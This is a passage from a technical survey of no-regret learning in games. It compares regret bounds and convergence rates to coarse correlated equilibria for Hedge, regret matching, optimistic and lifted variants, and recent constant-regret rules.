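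The analysis adds up the squares of the positive regrets. Let r(b) be the amount that the current round adds to ρ(b). The average of r(b) under the player's own probabilities is always zero, and those probabilities are proportional to the positive regrets. The cross term in the square therefore vanishes, and the sum grows by at most Σ_b r(b)², which is at most d when losses lie in [0,1]. After T rounds the sum is at most dT, and no single regret can exceed its square root:

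R(T) ≤ √(dT).

The bound grows much faster with d than Hedge's does. With ten actions, it is about twice the bound for Hedge with a falling rate, and with a thousand it is 12 times as large. In practice, variants of regret matching do far better than this comparison suggests. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, point out that one variant, regret matching⁺, was central to the programs that mastered poker. Regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero after every round, so a player can return to an action that did badly early on as soon as it starts to do well.

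Anagnostides and colleagues also show that the CCE guarantee implies little about current strategies. They study potential games, in which a single function gives every player's gain or loss from changing action. In some two-player potential games, the average play of regret matching is an ε-CCE after on the order of 1/ε² rounds, but the players' current strategies take exponentially many rounds in 1/ε to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium. The one good action has negative regret for longer and longer stretches, and play stalls until that regret becomes positive. Regret matching⁺ needs only on the order of 1/ε⁴ rounds to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium.

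NormalHedge combines features of regret matching and Hedge. Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*, analyse a version that gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to

ρ(b) exp(ρ(b)²/(2τ)),

and all other actions zero. Here τ is an internal clock, which advances after each round just enough to keep a certain total over all actions constant. If all actions have the same loss, the clock does not move, so uneventful rounds cost nothing. Regret is at most

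√((τ₀ + 2V)(ln(τ₀ + 2V) + 2 ln d)),

where V adds up the squares of the per-round regrets r(b), averaged over the actions with weights that the algorithm determines. The player does not need T, but the clock's starting value τ₀ = max{512e²M² ln d, 1} depends on the range M. For ten actions and losses in [0,1], τ₀ is about 8,700, and the bound is 345 even if V is zero. A falling rate has a better guarantee for the first 50,000 rounds, so the new bound helps only in long games with little variation.

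### What knowing the horizon is worth

These bounds compare particular algorithms, but the value of knowing T is the gap between the best algorithm that is given T and the best one that is not.

For two actions and a known horizon, Cover's optimum is about 0.399√T. Luo and Schapire studied an adversary who can stop the game at any moment, and divided the regret at that moment by the best possible regret for a player who had known when the game would end. They proved that every algorithm for two actions can be forced to a ratio of at least √2. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues then found the exact optimum: the smallest anytime regret is

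0.653√t,

or 1.64 times the value for a known horizon. When coin flips set the losses, the lead of one action over the other is a random walk, and its size relative to √t keeps fluctuating. An adversary who can choose when to stop will wait for a favourable moment. Ignoring a warm-up period does not help the player, because the adversary can still force regret arbitrarily close to 0.653√t afterwards.

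The optimal algorithm depends only on the round t and the current lead g. For large t, it plays the trailing action with probability close to

½ (1 − erfi(g/√(2t))/erfi(γ/√2)), where erfi(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(z²) dz,

as long as g is below γ√t. The constant γ ≈ 1.307 comes from the study of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and the optimal regret is (γ/2)√t. Once the lead exceeds γ√t, the player abandons the trailing action altogether, which Hedge never does. The table compares the probabilities after 10,000 rounds.

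| Lead of the better action | Optimal anytime rule | Hedge with ηₜ = 2√(ln d/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 131 | 0 | 0.10 |

For more than two actions, most of the known regret values are for players who know the horizon. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues list the values for three and four actions. Calder and Drenska (2026) added the value for five in *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* by solving a differential equation that describes the game for large T. The next table gives each regret as a multiple of √T.

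| Actions d | Best possible, T known | Hedge, T known | Hedge with a falling rate, T unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.399 | 0.589 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 0.532 | 0.741 | 1.048 |
| 4 | 0.627 | 0.833 | 1.177 |
| 5 | 0.692 | 0.897 | 1.269 |

For many actions, the question stayed open much longer. In 2022, the best anytime bound was still √(T ln d), and no one had ruled out √(T ln d/2), the optimum for a known horizon. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (Harvey, Liaw and Portella, 2022) gave evidence that the smaller bound was achievable by reaching it, without knowing the horizon, in a continuous-time model where the actions' totals follow independent Brownian motions. Many lower bounds come from independent random losses, so any proof of a gap between the two bounds would have needed a different kind of adversary.

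An algorithm by Cai, Gupta and colleagues settled the matter in September 2026. According to Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, its regret at every round t is at most

(1 + O(√(ln ln d/ln d))) √(t ln d/2).

The factor in front tends to 1 as the number of actions d grows, so in that limit knowing the horizon gives no advantage to leading order. But the convergence is slow. √(ln ln d/ln d) is 0.60 for ten actions and still 0.44 for a million, before multiplying by the constant hidden in the O-notation. For moderate d, the factor of √2 from a falling learning rate is a safer figure.

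A random horizon is easier to handle than one that an adversary controls. Luo and Schapire considered a player who knows only the probability of each horizon. If exactly one action loses 1 in each round and the others lose nothing, this player's best expected regret equals the average of the best regrets for known horizons. The optimal strategy in each round averages the strategies for all horizons that are still possible, weighted by their current probabilities. With general losses, this equality fails for some distributions of the horizon. But Calder and Drenska showed that if the game has the same small chance of ending after every round, the equality holds for up to five actions, and approximately for very many. It is not known whether it holds exactly for six or more.

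Luo and Schapire also turned this strategy into an anytime algorithm, in which the player pretends that the horizon is random. With a suitable family of distributions for the pretended horizon, regret is of order √T at every T. A uniform distribution up to some huge number fails because the player mixes almost evenly whatever happens, and a constant chance of stopping each round also fails. The method also works when the unknown quantity is L*.

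### Random losses

In the worst case, a player who knows T does better. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that the opposite can be true when losses are random. They assume that the loss vectors are independent draws from one distribution, under which the best action's expected loss is lower than every other action's by at least Δ. With at least three actions and the falling rate 2√(ln d/t), expected regret towards that action is at most

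(4 ln d + 25)/Δ,

however long the game lasts. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Hedge with a rate tuned to the horizon still has regret of order √(T ln d) on such losses, and the doubling trick fails to adapt as well.

The simplest case is one in which one action never loses and the other nine always lose 1, so that Δ = 1. Hedge's regret is then:

| Learning rate | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
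|---|---|---|
| Falling, 2√(ln d/t) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Tuned to the known horizon | 54 | 537 |
| Restarted by doubling | 171 | 1,334 |

A player who expects a million rounds starts with a tiny learning rate and takes thousands of rounds to stop playing bad actions. A player who restarts must relearn which action is good in every phase, more slowly each time. A player with a falling rate learns fast at the start, when a high rate adds little to the worst-case bound. The later slowdown does no harm because the good action already has a much lower total loss than the others.

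The proof for general Δ divides the game at about round ln d/Δ². Before then, the best action may not yet stand out from random variation, but the worst-case bound limits regret to the order of ln d/Δ. Afterwards, the best action very probably leads by at least Δt/2, and the learning rate is still high enough that the total probability of the other actions quickly approaches zero. The bound has large constants, however. With ten actions and Δ = 0.1, it is 342, which is better than the worst-case guarantee √(T ln d) only after about 51,000 rounds.

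Some algorithms that adjust to the losses can still achieve lower regret than Hedge with a falling rate in random problems where the best action's advantage varies little from round to round. Hedge's long-run regret depends only on Δ, so low variation doesn't reduce it.

### The error in games at every round

If every player of a game uses the falling rate, the average of their joint strategies after any number of rounds T is an ε-CCE with

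ε = √(ln d/T).

The players do not need to agree on a horizon, and the error goes to zero, whereas with a fixed learning rate it levels off above zero. Each player may also use a different rule from the following table, because ε is the largest of the players' average regrets. The table's figures are guarantees for ten actions and losses in [0,1].

| Rule | Must know | Regret bound | Bound at T = 10,000 | Rounds for ε = 0.01 |
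|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge tuned to T | T and the range | √(T ln d/2) | 107 | 11,513 |
| Hedge restarted by doubling | the range | 3.41√(T ln d/2) | 366 | 134,205 |
| Hedge with a falling rate | the range | √(T ln d) | 152 | 23,026 |
| AdaHedge | neither | √(T ln d) + 2 | 154 | 23,424 |
| Regret matching | neither | √(dT) | 316 | 100,000 |

In all five cases the error falls as 1/√T, so not knowing T increases the error only by a constant factor. With a falling rate, the error is √2 times larger, and reaching the same error takes twice as many rounds. Not knowing the range of the losses either adds almost nothing to AdaHedge's error.

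The record of sampled actions needs a further correction. The sampling term √(2 ln(nd/δ)/T) holds with probability 1 − δ at one round T chosen in advance. Replacing δ with δ/(T(T + 1)) makes it hold at all rounds at once with the same probability, because the failure probabilities then add up to δ over all T. For two players with three actions each and δ = 0.05, this raises the term after 10,000 rounds from 0.031 to 0.068. Some increase is unavoidable. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues show that an opponent who sees a player's sampled actions and chooses when to stop can force regret of order √(T ln ln T), which the opponent cannot do when the horizon is fixed.

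The result for random losses has a counterpart in games. Mourtada and Gaïffas extend their bound to losses that need not be random, as long as one action eventually outperforms all others by at least Δ per round on average. The regret of Hedge with a falling rate then stays bounded, with an extra term of order ln(1/Δ)/Δ. The condition holds in a game when play settles on an equilibrium in which each player has one strictly best action, as when two players end up in different bins. The error of σ̄ then falls as 1/T, even though no player planned for this. If play never settles like this, the guarantee remains 1/√T.

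## Optimism and convergence faster than one over the square root of T

No rule can guarantee regret below order √T against arbitrary losses. In self-play, players who forecast their next loss vectors can achieve much lower regret, and the error of σ̄ then falls at a rate close to 1/T.

### Why the next loss vector resembles the last

The loss table is fixed, so an action's expected loss can change only when an opponent changes strategy. Let mᵢᵗ be the amount of probability that player i moves between rounds t − 1 and t, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in xᵢ. Let Δᵢᵗ be the largest change in any entry of player i's loss vector between the same rounds. If the opponents switch to their new strategies one at a time, each switch changes an entry by at most the probability moved, because losses lie in [0,1]. Hence

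Δᵢᵗ ≤ Σ_{j≠i} mⱼᵗ.

For example, if five players use plain Hedge with η = 0.04, each shifts at most 0.01 of their probability per round, so no entry of any loss vector changes by more than 0.04.

### The Optimistic Hedge update

Optimistic Hedge uses the last loss vector as its forecast of the next one and adds this forecast to the past losses. It plays action b with probability proportional to

exp(−η (Cᵢᵗ(b) + ℓᵢᵗ⁻¹(b))), with ℓᵢ⁰ = 0.

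Cᵢᵗ(b) already includes the loss from round t − 1, so Optimistic Hedge counts that loss twice. Suppose a player with η = ln 2 chooses between left and right, and in round 1 left has loss 1 and right has loss 0. In round 2, plain Hedge plays left with probability 1/3, and Optimistic Hedge plays it with probability 1/5. If the same losses return in round 2, optimism lowers the player's expected loss from 1/3 to 1/5. If the losses reverse, optimism raises it from 2/3 to 4/5.

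Rakhlin and Sridharan had shown that this kind of double counting gives average regret of order 1/T in two-player zero-sum games. *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* extended the idea to finite games with any number of players.

### A regret bound that depends on changes in the losses

The extension rests on an inequality that holds for one player facing any sequence of losses:

R(T) ≤ ln d/η + η Σₜ (Δᵗ)² − (1/η) Σₜ (mᵗ)².

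The slow-start term is the same as for Hedge. In place of ηT/8, the player pays only for errors in the forecast, and the last term gives the player credit for moving. (The paper writes 1/(4η) in the last term because it measures movement by the full sum of absolute changes, which is 2m.)

The proof compares xᵗ with gᵗ, the strategy that plain Hedge would form from the losses of rounds 1 to t. It measures the difference between two distributions by their relative entropy, KL(p‖q) = Σ_b p(b) ln(p(b)/q(b)), which is never negative.

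1. Let u be the distribution that always plays the best fixed action. The regret from round t splits into three parts:
(xᵗ − u) · ℓᵗ = (xᵗ − gᵗ) · (ℓᵗ − ℓᵗ⁻¹) + (xᵗ − gᵗ) · ℓᵗ⁻¹ + (gᵗ − u) · ℓᵗ.
2. Suppose that multiplying each p(b) by exp(−ηv(b)) and rescaling gives q. Taking logarithms shows that, for every distribution w,
η(q − w) · v = KL(w‖p) − KL(w‖q) − KL(q‖p).
3. Both xᵗ and gᵗ arise from gᵗ⁻¹ in this way, with v = ℓᵗ⁻¹ for xᵗ and v = ℓᵗ for gᵗ. The last two parts in step 1 therefore add up to
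(1/η) [KL(u‖gᵗ⁻¹) − KL(u‖gᵗ) − KL(gᵗ‖xᵗ) − KL(xᵗ‖gᵗ⁻¹)].
4. When the rounds are added up, the terms containing u cancel except for the first, which is ln d, and the last, which only lowers the total.
5. By Pinsker's inequality, relative entropy is at least twice the square of the probability that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. The path from xᵗ⁻¹ to xᵗ can go through gᵗ⁻¹, so (mᵗ)² is at most twice the sum of the squares of the two legs. The remaining terms therefore subtract at least (1/η) Σₜ (mᵗ)².
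6. The strategies xᵗ and gᵗ differ only because the forecast was wrong, and the same inequality shows that they are at most ηΔᵗ/2 apart. The first part in step 1 is therefore at most η(Δᵗ)².

### How one player's movement pays for another's loss changes

In a game, the loss changes that cost one player regret come from the movements that earn the other players credit. Squaring the bound on Δᵢᵗ gives

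(Δᵢᵗ)² ≤ (n − 1) Σ_{j≠i} (mⱼᵗ)².

Each player's movement appears in this bound for n − 1 opponents. Summed over all players, the squared loss changes are therefore at most (n − 1)² times the squared movements. If η ≤ 1/(n − 1), the credits cover the whole cost from round 2 on. Round 1 adds at most η per player, since there is no earlier loss vector to use as a forecast. At η = 1/(n − 1), the players' regrets then satisfy

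R₁(T) + … + Rₙ(T) ≤ n(n − 1) ln d + 2

for every T. The original paper uses half this learning rate and obtains about twice the bound. In either case, the learning rate depends on the number of players and not on the horizon.

### Why a small sum of regrets is not enough

The error of σ̄ depends on the largest regret, which can be large even when the sum of the regrets is small. If one player has a regret of −1,000, a bound of 7 on the sum allows another player a regret of 1,007. Regret can be this negative, since the drivers who take turns at the crossing each have a regret of −T/12.

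Two-player zero-sum games avoid the problem. There the sum of the regrets cannot be negative, because it equals T times the total amount the players could gain by deviating from their average strategies. With η = 1/2,

0 ≤ R₁(T) + R₂(T) ≤ 4 ln d + 1 − (3/2) Σₜ ((m₁ᵗ)² + (m₂ᵗ)²).

The total squared movement is therefore at most (8 ln d + 2)/3, however long the game lasts. Substituting this bound into each player's inequality gives a regret of at most (10/3) ln d + 5/6. For ten actions this is about 8.5, so the players can guarantee an error of 0.01 after 851 rounds, compared with 11,513 for plain Hedge.

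In other games, the players can keep moving if the sum is very negative, so the argument fails. Much of the later work on fast convergence is about getting around this problem.

### Regret of order T^(1/4) and T^(1/6)

The simplest solution is to ignore the credit for movement and choose a learning rate low enough to keep the forecasts accurate. Optimistic Hedge changes the ratio between two weights by at most a factor of e^(3η) per round, which moves less than η of the probability. Every Δᵢᵗ after round 1 is then at most (n − 1)η, and

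Rᵢ(T) ≤ ln d/η + η + (n − 1)²η³T.

With η = (n − 1)^(−1/2) T^(−1/4), this gives

Rᵢ(T) ≤ (ln d + 1) √(n − 1) T^(1/4) + 1.

The error of σ̄ therefore falls as T^(−3/4). For two players with ten actions each, it is at most 0.01 after about 2,300 rounds.

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* also tests Optimistic Hedge in a simulated auction, in which four bidders each choose one of four items and bid a whole number from 1 to 20. With η = 0.1 for both rules, the largest individual regret was much lower under Optimistic Hedge than under plain Hedge. Bids were also steadier under Optimistic Hedge, while those under plain Hedge followed a sawtooth pattern. The total value of the allocations was nearly the same under both rules.

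The paper adds a version of the doubling trick to protect players against opponents who do not follow the rule. Each player guesses the sum of the squared changes in losses instead of the horizon. Regret is then of order √T against any opponents and T^(1/4) when all players follow the rule, up to logarithmic factors.

For two players, *Hedging in games* improves the rate by using the credit for movement. Its main lemma shows that a player whose losses barely change also barely moves. More precisely, player 1's total squared movement is at most of order ln d + η Σₜ Δ₁ᵗ. This movement limits the changes in player 2's losses. Player 2's own movement, in turn, is at least Δ₁ᵗ in every round after the first, because no one else can change player 1's losses. For some constant k, player 2's regret is then at most of order ln d/η plus

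Σₜ (kη²Δ₁ᵗ − (Δ₁ᵗ)²/η).

Each term of this sum is at most k²η⁵/4, whatever the value of Δ₁ᵗ. Setting η = (ln d/T)^(1/6) balances ln d/η against Tη⁵ and gives regret of order T^(1/6) (ln d)^(5/6), so the error falls as T^(−5/6). With three or more players, we can no longer infer from a change in one player's losses how much a particular opponent moved.

### Regret of order log⁴ T

Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2023), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, a revised version of a 2021 paper, proved a far stronger bound for the same algorithm. They replace the credit for movement with a credit for differences between the actions' losses. Up to factors close to 1 when η is small, their inequality is

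R(T) ≤ ln d/η + (η/2) Σₜ Var(ℓᵗ − ℓᵗ⁻¹) − (η/2) Σₜ Var(ℓᵗ⁻¹),

where Var is the variance across actions under the player's own mixed strategy in round t. Regret is low if the losses change less from round to round than they differ between actions. The bound applies to each player separately, so another player's negative regret does no harm.

To show that the losses change slowly enough, the proof looks at higher-order differences. The first-order difference is the change in the loss vector from one round to the next, the second-order difference is the change in that change, and so on up to order log T. The argument has two stages:

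- **Upwards.** Losses are averages over the opponents' strategies, and under Optimistic Hedge these strategies depend smoothly on η times the past losses. Each further order of differencing brings in another small factor. The differences therefore shrink exponentially with the order, until they are negligible.
- **Downwards.** Starting from the highest order, the proof works back to show that the first-order differences are small compared with the losses themselves.

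A sine wave shows why high-order differences contain this information. Taking differences once multiplies the height of a wave with a period of P rounds by 2 sin(π/P), which is above 1 for periods shorter than six rounds and below 1 for longer ones. Repeated differencing therefore magnifies fast oscillations. If the high-order differences are tiny, the losses can contain almost no fast oscillation, and slow oscillations are easy to forecast.

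The result is that the total variance of the changes is at most half the total variance of the losses, plus a term of order log⁵ T. With η = 1/(Cn log⁴ T) for a large constant C, every player's regret is of order n ln d log⁴ T, and the error of σ̄ is of order

n ln d log⁴ T/T.

This is an exponential improvement in the dependence on T, but it helps only in very long games. Even without the constants, (ln T)⁴ doesn't fall below √T until about 200 billion rounds.

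### Regret of order log T by lifting

*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning Dynamics for General Convex Games* (Farina, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2022) removed the effect of negative regret by giving each player an extra variable, λ. The player's internal algorithm chooses λ between 0 and 1 and divides it among the d actions. The player then divides these amounts by λ to get a mixed strategy.

The internal algorithm measures every action's loss relative to the player's own expected loss, so its own score is exactly zero in every round. In hindsight, the best fixed choice is to put λ = 1 on the best action if the player's regret is positive, and to set λ = 0 if it is negative. The regret of the internal algorithm is therefore

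max{0, Rᵢ(T)}.

A sum of such terms cannot be negative, so the argument for zero-sum games now works in every game. It bounds the players' total squared movement by order log T, which in turn bounds each player's regret.

The internal algorithm is optimistic but replaces Hedge's exponential weights with a rule based on logarithms. This keeps the relative change in each probability small, at the cost of a slow-start term of (d + 1) ln T/η instead of ln d/η. For losses in [0,1], the learning rate is 1/(64n) and the guarantee is

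Rᵢ(T) ≤ 6 + 128n(d + 1) ln T.

Dividing by T gives the error of σ̄. The method also covers games in which players choose from a continuous range, such as firms deciding how much to produce. But its bound grows in proportion to the number of actions, and the constants are large. For two players with ten actions each, its bound is lower than plain Hedge's only after about 3.3 billion rounds.

### Cautious optimism

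Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, reduced the dependence on the number of actions from d to ln² d. Their rule is Optimistic Hedge with a learning rate that falls when a player is doing too well. Slowing that player can help because the error of σ̄ depends on the player with the most regret, and the others may be unable to keep up with a player who is far ahead.

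Let r(b) be the player's regret so far for not having always played b, with the last round counted twice. In each round, the player chooses the learning rate λ between 0 and a cap η that maximises

(α − 1) ln λ + ln Σ_b exp(λ r(b)),

and then plays b with probability proportional to exp(λ r(b)). The parameter α is of order ln² d. Normally λ equals η, and the rule is ordinary Optimistic Hedge. If the player has done much better than every fixed action, all the regrets are far below zero, and λ falls to roughly (α − 1) divided by the size of the largest one. The player then mixes more evenly. As the lead shrinks, λ rises again, unlike the learning rates in the previous section, which only fall.

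Soleymani and colleagues prove that λ changes by a factor of at most about 1.4 per round, so opponents can still forecast their losses. They also show that choosing λ in this way is equivalent to another form of lifting. It therefore gives a bound on max{0, Rᵢ(T)}, and the rest of the proof proceeds as before. For losses in [0,1], the cap is η = min{1/25, 1/(6√2 n)}, and with α = 2 + 2 ln d + 70 ln² d the guarantee is

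Rᵢ(T) ≤ 3 + max{25 + 6√2 n, 12√2 n} (α ln T + ln d).

The error of σ̄ is therefore of order (n ln² d log T)/T. This guarantee holds at every T without players knowing the horizon in advance. The log⁴ T result, by contrast, requires a learning rate that depends on T and applies only if T exceeds Cn log⁴ T. A variant keeps regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, against arbitrary opponents.

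This bound grows more slowly with d than the one from lifting, but it is larger in small games. For two players with ten actions each, it multiplies ln T by about 15,900, compared with 2,816 for lifting. Cautious optimism has the smaller bound only above about 420 actions. With these constants, a player with ten actions in a two-player game also slows its learning only when its total loss is about 9,400 units below that of the best fixed action.

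In *Cautious Optimism*, Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025) turn the method into a wrapper for a broad class of regularised learning rules. Each player can use a different rule from this class and still have regret of order log T. The 2022 lifting method is a special case. The same learning rate also keeps the sum of the regrets constant, whereas ordinary optimistic rules need one rate for a constant sum and another for individual regret of order T^(1/4). In 2026, three groups, including Soleymani and Piliouras, removed the dependence on T altogether (see the next section).

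### Clairvoyant multiplicative weights

A player who knew the next loss vector would not need a forecast. Piliouras, Sim and Skoulakis (2022), in *Beyond Time-Average Convergence*, consider an update in which all players respond to the losses that their new strategies are about to produce:

xᵢᵗ⁺¹(b) is proportional to xᵢᵗ(b) exp(−η ℓᵢᵗ⁺¹(b)).

Setting v = ℓᵢᵗ⁺¹ in the identity from step 2 of the proof above bounds each player's regret by ln d/η. Using this v is difficult because ℓᵢᵗ⁺¹ depends on strategies that the other players are choosing in the same way.

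If η is below 1/(n − 1), the players can solve this system by repetition. They play a guess, observe the resulting losses, compute a new guess from the same starting strategies and play again. Each repetition multiplies the distance to the solution by at most η(n − 1), so about log T repetitions give an accurate answer. The players then treat the last repetition as the real round and begin the next search.

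With η = 1/(2(n − 1)), each repetition at least halves the distance. In a two-player game of 10,000 rounds with ten actions each, if each search takes 14 rounds, the players select about 714 rounds. Their average play over these rounds has an error of about 0.0065, plus a small approximation term, compared with 0.0107 for plain Hedge over all 10,000 rounds. In general, the error is of order (n ln d log T)/T.

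The guarantee covers only the selected rounds, and the players' regret over the whole game may grow in proportion to T. All players must also agree on when each search starts. If one of them is a round early or late, the others mistake guesses for real strategies. Piliouras and colleagues argue that this is acceptable when one designer programs all the players to compute an equilibrium. The method is a poor model of independent players, who need protection if others behave differently.

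The following table gives the learning rates and errors for losses in [0,1]. The errors leave out constant factors.

| Rule | Learning rate | Error of the average joint play |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | √(8 ln d/T) | √(ln d/T) |
| Optimistic Hedge | (n − 1)^(−1/2) T^(−1/4) | √n ln d/T^(3/4) |
| Optimistic Hedge, two players | (ln d/T)^(1/6) | (ln d)^(5/6)/T^(5/6) |
| Optimistic Hedge, higher-order analysis | 1/(Cn log⁴ T) | n ln d log⁴ T/T |
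| Lifting | 1/(64n) | nd log T/T |
| Cautious optimism | at most min{1/25, 1/(6√2 n)} | n ln² d log T/T |
| Clairvoyant weights | below 1/(n − 1) | n ln d log T/T, selected rounds only |

### Games with states

In many applications, players' actions affect the situations they face later. A Markov game models this with a set of states. In each step of an episode, the players see the current state and act, and their joint action determines their losses and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy specifies a mixed strategy for every state and step. In an ε-CCE, no player can gain more than ε by committing beforehand to a different policy.

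In *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) improved the best known rate for these games from log⁵ T/T to log T/T. Each player runs a separate copy of cautious optimism for every state and step. An action's loss includes an estimate of the losses that will follow it, and the players update these estimates backwards from the last step of the episode.

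The estimates change as the players learn, so each copy effectively faces a changing game. The algorithm therefore weights rounds differently, both in each copy's regret and in the final average. At each step of an episode, the resulting joint policy draws a past round at random according to these weights and follows the players' strategies for that step in that round.

The error grows only as ln² d, as in ordinary games. The fastest known method for reaching a correlated equilibrium of a Markov game has the same dependence on T, but its error grows as d^2.5. The result assumes that players can obtain exact expected losses and transition probabilities, given the others' current policies. Players who had to estimate these from experience would also face sampling error.

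## Regret bounded by a constant and convergence at rate 1/T

Logarithmic regret grows slowly but without limit. If every player's regret instead stays below a constant K however long the game lasts, then after T rounds σ̄ is an ε-CCE with ε = K/T. Reaching an error of ε then takes at most K/ε rounds, compared with a number proportional to 1/ε² when the regret bound grows like √T.

When regret is bounded by a constant, players also do not need to know the horizon to choose a learning rate. Under plain Hedge with a fixed η, the bound on the error never falls below η/8. With constant regret, players can fix η before the first round and their error still goes to zero.

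Optimistic Hedge keeps regret bounded by a constant in two-player zero-sum games. It was an open question whether any uncoupled rule could do this in every finite game until the end of August 2026, when *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) gave the first such rule. *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) independently reached the same goal within days.

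### Forecasts from many past rounds

Both of these rules forecast from many past rounds instead of only the last one. Let

rᵗ(b) = xᵗ · ℓᵗ − ℓᵗ(b)

be the advantage of action b in round t, meaning the amount by which b did better than the player's own mixed strategy. The sum of these advantages over past rounds is the regret ρ(b) that regret matching uses.

The rule of Liu and colleagues, ECHO-OFTRL, keeps n running averages for each action, where n is the number of players. With κ = 1 − 1/n, the averages start at zero and update by

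aₕᵗ⁺¹ = κ aₕᵗ + (1 − κ)(rᵗ − a₁ᵗ − … − aₕ₋₁ᵗ), for h = 1, …, n.

The forecast is the sum of the running averages. The first tracks an action's advantage, the second tracks the errors of the first, and each later one tracks the error that remains. Suppose there are two players and an action's advantage rises by 0.01 every round. Optimistic Hedge uses the last value as its forecast, so it is always 0.01 too low. The first running average settles 0.02 too low, but the second converges to this 0.02 error, so their sum becomes exact. With n players, the forecast can follow any polynomial trend of degree up to n − 1.

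Ordinary extrapolation could follow the same trends, but it magnifies rapid oscillations. With ten players, an advantage that alternates between +1 and −1 would cause forecast errors of up to 1,024. The running averages reduce the error to about 1.67.

The order of the forecast depends on the number of players because influence passes from player to player. Player 1's losses change because an opponent moved, that opponent moved because their own losses changed, and so on. The proof follows these chains, using one order of the forecast for each link. If a chain returns to a player it has already passed through, the negative term for that player's movement in the regret bound offsets the error. A chain whose error has not been offset must therefore reach a new player at every link, so with n players it can have at most n − 1 links.

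ECHO-OFTRL also uses lifting, so one player's negative regret cannot offset another's positive regret. In each round, the player finds a number λ between 0 and 1 by binary search, then plays the Hedge strategy for the past advantages plus the forecast, with learning rate η√λ. As in cautious optimism, a player learns more slowly when it has done much better than any fixed action would have.

Liu and colleagues prove that the players' positive regrets add up to at most

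2¹¹² n²¹ (1 + ln(d + 1))⁴.

For two players with ten actions each, this is about 1.5 × 10⁴², and the learning rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰. At that rate, no player's strategy would change noticeably in any number of rounds that could be played. The theorem shows that constant regret is possible, and no attempt was made to optimise its exponents.

The rule of Abbadi and colleagues, HOOD, defines its forecast mᵗ by a recurrence:

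mᵗ = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ (n+1 choose k) [(1 − κᵏ) rᵗ⁻ᵏ + κᵏ mᵗ⁻ᵏ], with κ = n/(n + 1) and k from 1 to n + 1.

Solving the recurrence gives exactly the forecast that ECHO-OFTRL would use with one more player. The two rules differ in how they turn the forecast into a strategy, and Abbadi and colleagues expand the losses term by term where Liu and colleagues use a recursive bound. The result is far smaller. For losses in [0,1], HOOD guarantees every player a regret of at most

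22.5 (n + 1)³ (16 + 4 ln d + ln² d),

or about 18,500 for two players with ten actions each.

### Multiplying the weights by a one-step forecast

Soleymani and Piliouras showed in September 2026 that a forecast from the last round alone is enough. Their rule, multiplicatively optimistic regret matching (MORM), plays action b with probability proportional to

w(ηρ(b)) · (1 + 4η rᵗ⁻¹(b)),

where c = 2 + ln d, η = 1/(32√n) and

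- w(z) = (1 + z/c)^(c−2) for z ≥ 0,
- w(z) = (1 − z/c)^(−c) for z ≤ 0.

The first factor reflects all past rounds, and the second adjusts it for the last round. With two players, η is about 0.022, so the last round changes a weight by at most 9%. Optimistic Hedge instead adds the forecast to the past losses before computing the weights. When both use the same small learning rate, MORM's correction is about four times as strong as Optimistic Hedge's.

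The reason for multiplying appears in the proof, which modifies the analysis of regret matching. There, the sum of squared positive regrets grew each round by a cross term, which was zero, and a squared term, which was positive. MORM makes the cross term negative. In place of the sum of squares, the proof tracks the potential

Ψ = c · (Σ_b f(ηρ(b)/c)^(c−1))^(1/(c−1)),

where f(z) is 1 + z for z ≥ 0 and 1/(1 − z) for z ≤ 0.

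1. Let p(b) be the derivative of Ψ with respect to ηρ(b). It equals w(ηρ(b)) times a factor that is the same for all actions.
2. In round t, Ψ grows by at most η Σ_b p(b) rᵗ(b) + (2η²/3) Σ_b p(b) rᵗ(b)².
3. The average of rᵗ(b) under the player's own probabilities is zero, and those probabilities are proportional to p(b)(1 + 4η rᵗ⁻¹(b)). Hence Σ_b p(b) rᵗ(b) = −4η Σ_b p(b) rᵗ⁻¹(b) rᵗ(b).
4. For any numbers y and z, −4yz ≤ 2(z − y)² − 2z². The growth of Ψ is therefore at most
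2η² Σ_b p(b) (rᵗ(b) − rᵗ⁻¹(b))² − (4η²/3) Σ_b p(b) rᵗ(b)².

The potential can rise only if the forecast was wrong. The negative term also covers the player's own movement, which is what spoils the opponents' forecasts. Soleymani and Piliouras use this to show that in self-play Ψ, which starts below 3c, never exceeds 4c. Since Ψ is always at least c + ηρ(b), no regret exceeds 3c/η, which gives

Rᵢ(T) ≤ 96√n (2 + ln d) for every T.

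The bound grows only as √n, compared with n³ for HOOD and n²¹ for ECHO-OFTRL. The factor √n comes from measuring changes in players' strategies by Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, instead of by the probability moved. Suppose nine opponents each raise the probability of one action from 0.50 to 0.51. Adding up the probability they move implies that a player's losses could change by up to 0.09. But because the opponents randomise independently, their small changes are hard to detect in the joint outcome. For independent players, the squared Hellinger distances add up, which limits the change in losses to 0.03. The learning rate therefore needs to shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

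Hellinger distance also makes changes to rarely played actions count for more. MORM's weights therefore fall as a power of the regret instead of exponentially, so the weight of a bad action changes little in relative terms from one round to the next. With ten actions and ηρ(b) = −10, action b has a weight of 0.0057, compared with 0.000045 under an exponential rule.

### Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate

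These three rules all change Optimistic Hedge. Three results from late 2026 established what the original rule can achieve when all players use the same fixed η.

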